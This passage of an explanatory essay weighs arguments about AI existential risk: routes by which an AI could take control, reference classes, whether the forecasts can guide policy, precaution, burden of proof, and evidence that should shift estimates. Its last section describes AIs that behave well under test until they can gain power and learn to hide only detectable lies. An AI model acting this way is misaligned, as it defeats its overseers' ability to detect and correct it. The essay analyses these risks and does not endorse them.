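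| How people could lose control | One AI far ahead? | AI that seeks control? | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI rules by manipulating people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One AI rules by hacking or weapons | Yes | Yes | Useful |
| Several AIs take power together | No | Yes | Useful |
| People hand over decisions bit by bit | No | No | No |
| A dictator rules with obedient AIs | Not necessarily | No | Useful |

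Suppose someone puts the total risk at 10%, with 2 percentage points coming from the first row. If she becomes certain that no AI could rule by manipulation alone, her total should fall by at most 2 points, to 8%. It should fall by less if an AI that couldn't manipulate people well enough would turn to hacking instead.

Her reason for doubting the first route also affects her other estimates. If she concludes that AIs will never seek control, she has to lower her estimates for the second and third rows as well. But if she only doubts that one AI will get far ahead, the risk from several AIs remains and could be higher.

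Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people have mistakenly dismissed existential risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, which would also make it easier to create other dangerous technologies. The reverse mistake would be to treat any evidence of risk from AI as evidence for a rogue superintelligence. For example, evidence that a dictator could use AI to stay in power raises the total risk, but it doesn't make an AI with its own plans more likely.

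### Comparisons with the past

A forecaster can estimate the risk from how often similar things have happened, rather than by listing steps. These past cases are called a reference class, and the estimate depends heavily on which cases the forecaster includes.

A simple formula called the rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time as

(times it has happened + 1) / (number of cases + 2)

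If a thousand important inventions have all left people in charge, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one won't at about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that eight of ten societies that met a far more powerful one lost control of their own affairs. The same rule gives the next such society a 75% chance of losing control. Both calculations are correct, but they don't show whether a superintelligence would be more like a new invention or a more powerful society.

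Carlsmith thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is suggestive but not conclusive. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people decide how to train their AIs and what to connect them to.

Past predictions of doom are another reference class. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would have overestimated how many countries would have nuclear weapons by 2021 and how much the weapons would be used. These cases are a good reason to distrust confident experts with a frightening theory. However, the record of predictions of human extinction can only contain failures, because nobody would be left to record a success. Predictions of smaller disasters have a mixed record. For example, a hurricane flooded New Orleans in 2005 after engineers and journalists had warned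 for years that one could.

Carlsmith also feels that visions of the future as specific as his own are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He adds that most of the people he talks to about AI risk are unusually worried about it, and that he can't fully correct for their influence.

### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any of these estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has anything comparable for an AI takeover, so forecasters have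 to guess. In the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters, some of their guesses differed by a factor of at least 100.

A forecaster's track record is weak evidence of how well they predict rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of seeing the first score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. One of these rules also gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to overestimate the probability.

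We therefore cannot use scores to choose between forecasts of 1% and one in a million. But this doesn't show that the higher figure is wrong, and the forecasters' disagreement is about whether an AI takeover is such a rare kind of event.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that P(doom) estimates have too little support to justify restricting what people may do. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, dismissed their essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and needs no set of past cases. That reply mostly misses the point, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events.

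Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, gives a better reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that probabilities can be useful for policy even when the event is rare or unique. They also let others check who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI progress, so the disagreement is mainly about forecasts of catastrophe.

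Governments can't avoid judging the risk by ignoring numerical estimates, since a government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such forecasts, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay objected that this claim is uncertain too, and that it has no better reference class than the forecasts do.

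Another commenter pointed out that every estimate in this debate depends on how much people will do to prevent a catastrophe. If astronomers expect someone to deflect an asteroid, they may put the chance of an impact near zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection mission because of that low estimate. Forecasters of AI risk seldom say what they have assumed about prevention, but Christiano gave one estimate of the risk and a much higher one that assumed companies would take no extra care. A government deciding how much care to require needs both numbers.

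### Large stakes and precaution

Another way to deal with uncertain probabilities is to argue that the stakes are so large that even a small chance matters. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The total is far larger if it includes everyone who might have lived in the future.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. The objection is that such arguments would also justify enormous spending against an alien invasion, and that they can support opposite policies. For example, if there is a small chance that only a superintelligence could save humanity from some future plague, the same reasoning supports building one as fast as possible.

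The objection is convincing against someone who says that the probability doesn't matter, but much weaker against someone who believes the risk is 5%. People insure their houses against fire even though the chance of one in a given year is far below 1%, and nobody accuses them of making Pascal's mistake. The argument from stakes therefore needs some evidence that the probability isn't tiny, but it doesn't need a precise number.

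The precautionary principle is a related idea. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A requirement that companies test their models for manipulation is easy to defend as cost-effective, because it would be useful against ordinary fraud too. The principle doesn't settle whether governments should stop AI development, because that would have large drawbacks of its own, including any resulting delay to cures.

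Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The commenter who said that uncertainty cuts both ways replied that policies should also do good if the risk is high. Together these make a reasonable test, which also shows when the exact probability matters. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 20% can all support a measure that is worth adopting at any risk above 0.5%, but they would have to settle their disagreement to agree on one that is worth adopting only above 10%.

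Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that worrying about distant catastrophes distracts people from the harm AI does now. Politicians have continued to pass laws about deepfakes and other present problems, although the two concerns may sometimes compete for money and attention.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because they believe a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Thorstad puts it on those who claim that AIs would seek total power, since a strong claim needs an equally strong argument.

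Some institutions put the burden of proof on whoever claims that something is safe. A drug company, for example, has to show that a new drug is safe enough before selling it. Swoboda and colleagues mention a reason to treat superintelligence similarly, which is that people would probably get only one chance to respond correctly. But regulators can test a drug on a few hundred volunteers before millions take it, and nobody knows of an equally good test for an AI that might behave well until it had enough power. Even a company whose AI was harmless might therefore never be able to prove it.

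A burden of proof is a rule for deciding what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. It should not affect the estimated probability. A juror can vote to acquit a man she thinks is probably guilty, and she would still be right to consider his probable guilt in her own dealings with him. In the same way, a politician can reject a ban on AI research for lack of proof without concluding that the risk is small.

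### What should change an estimate

An observation should change a reader's estimate of a premise only if it is more or less likely when the premise is true than when it is false. Suppose she gives a premise a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees something four times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Her odds become 4 to 4, so her new estimate is 50%. If the observation had been equally likely either way, she should have stayed at 20%, however alarming it was.

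| Premise | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One AI gets far ahead | A company speeds up its research repeatedly, each time before its rivals have matched the last speedup | Rivals still catch up within months when AI does most of the research |
| 2. It becomes very good at manipulation | AI gets people to make large sacrifices, and its influence grows over months of use | AI improves greatly at other tasks but hardly at persuasion |
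| 3. It has a reason to seek control | AIs in ordinary use gather power that their task doesn't need, and do so more as they improve | More capable AIs pass up safe opportunities to gain power, even when they believe nobody is watching |
| 4. Manipulation is enough to get control | Someone gains lasting control of a large institution by deception alone | Institutions keep stopping skilled manipulators who have fooled some of their staff |
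| 5. No comparable system stops it | AIs from rival developers miss the same attempts at manipulation, or help with them | Rival AIs catch attempts that the others miss, and people act on the warnings |

Some striking events would barely change these estimates. Another AI win in a debating contest would add little support for Premise 2, because AIs have already beaten champion debaters. A chatbot's frightening answer about ruling the world would add little support for Premise 3, because a harmless model could have learned that answer from science fiction.

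Good behaviour in a test may also be weak evidence, since an AI that wants power has a reason to behave well until it can gain power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) draws on Carlsmith's claim that some AIs will know whether they are in training or in use. If an AI knows this, its behaviour in training shows less about what it will do later.

Carlsmith calls early failures that people notice and correct "warning shots", such as an AI that lies or takes resources without permission. Warning shots should raise estimates for Premise 3, but a later decline in them would be harder to interpret. If a developer penalises a model for lying, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid only the lies that the developer can detect. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting what people will catch, so there could be fewer warning shots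 even if the underlying problem remained. Evidence that an AI could not easily fake would be stronger. For example, researchers could train some models to have hidden aims and ask a separate team to find them by examining the models' internal workings. If the team usually succeeded, and then found no such aim in a new model, there would be good reason to lower the estimate for Premise 3.
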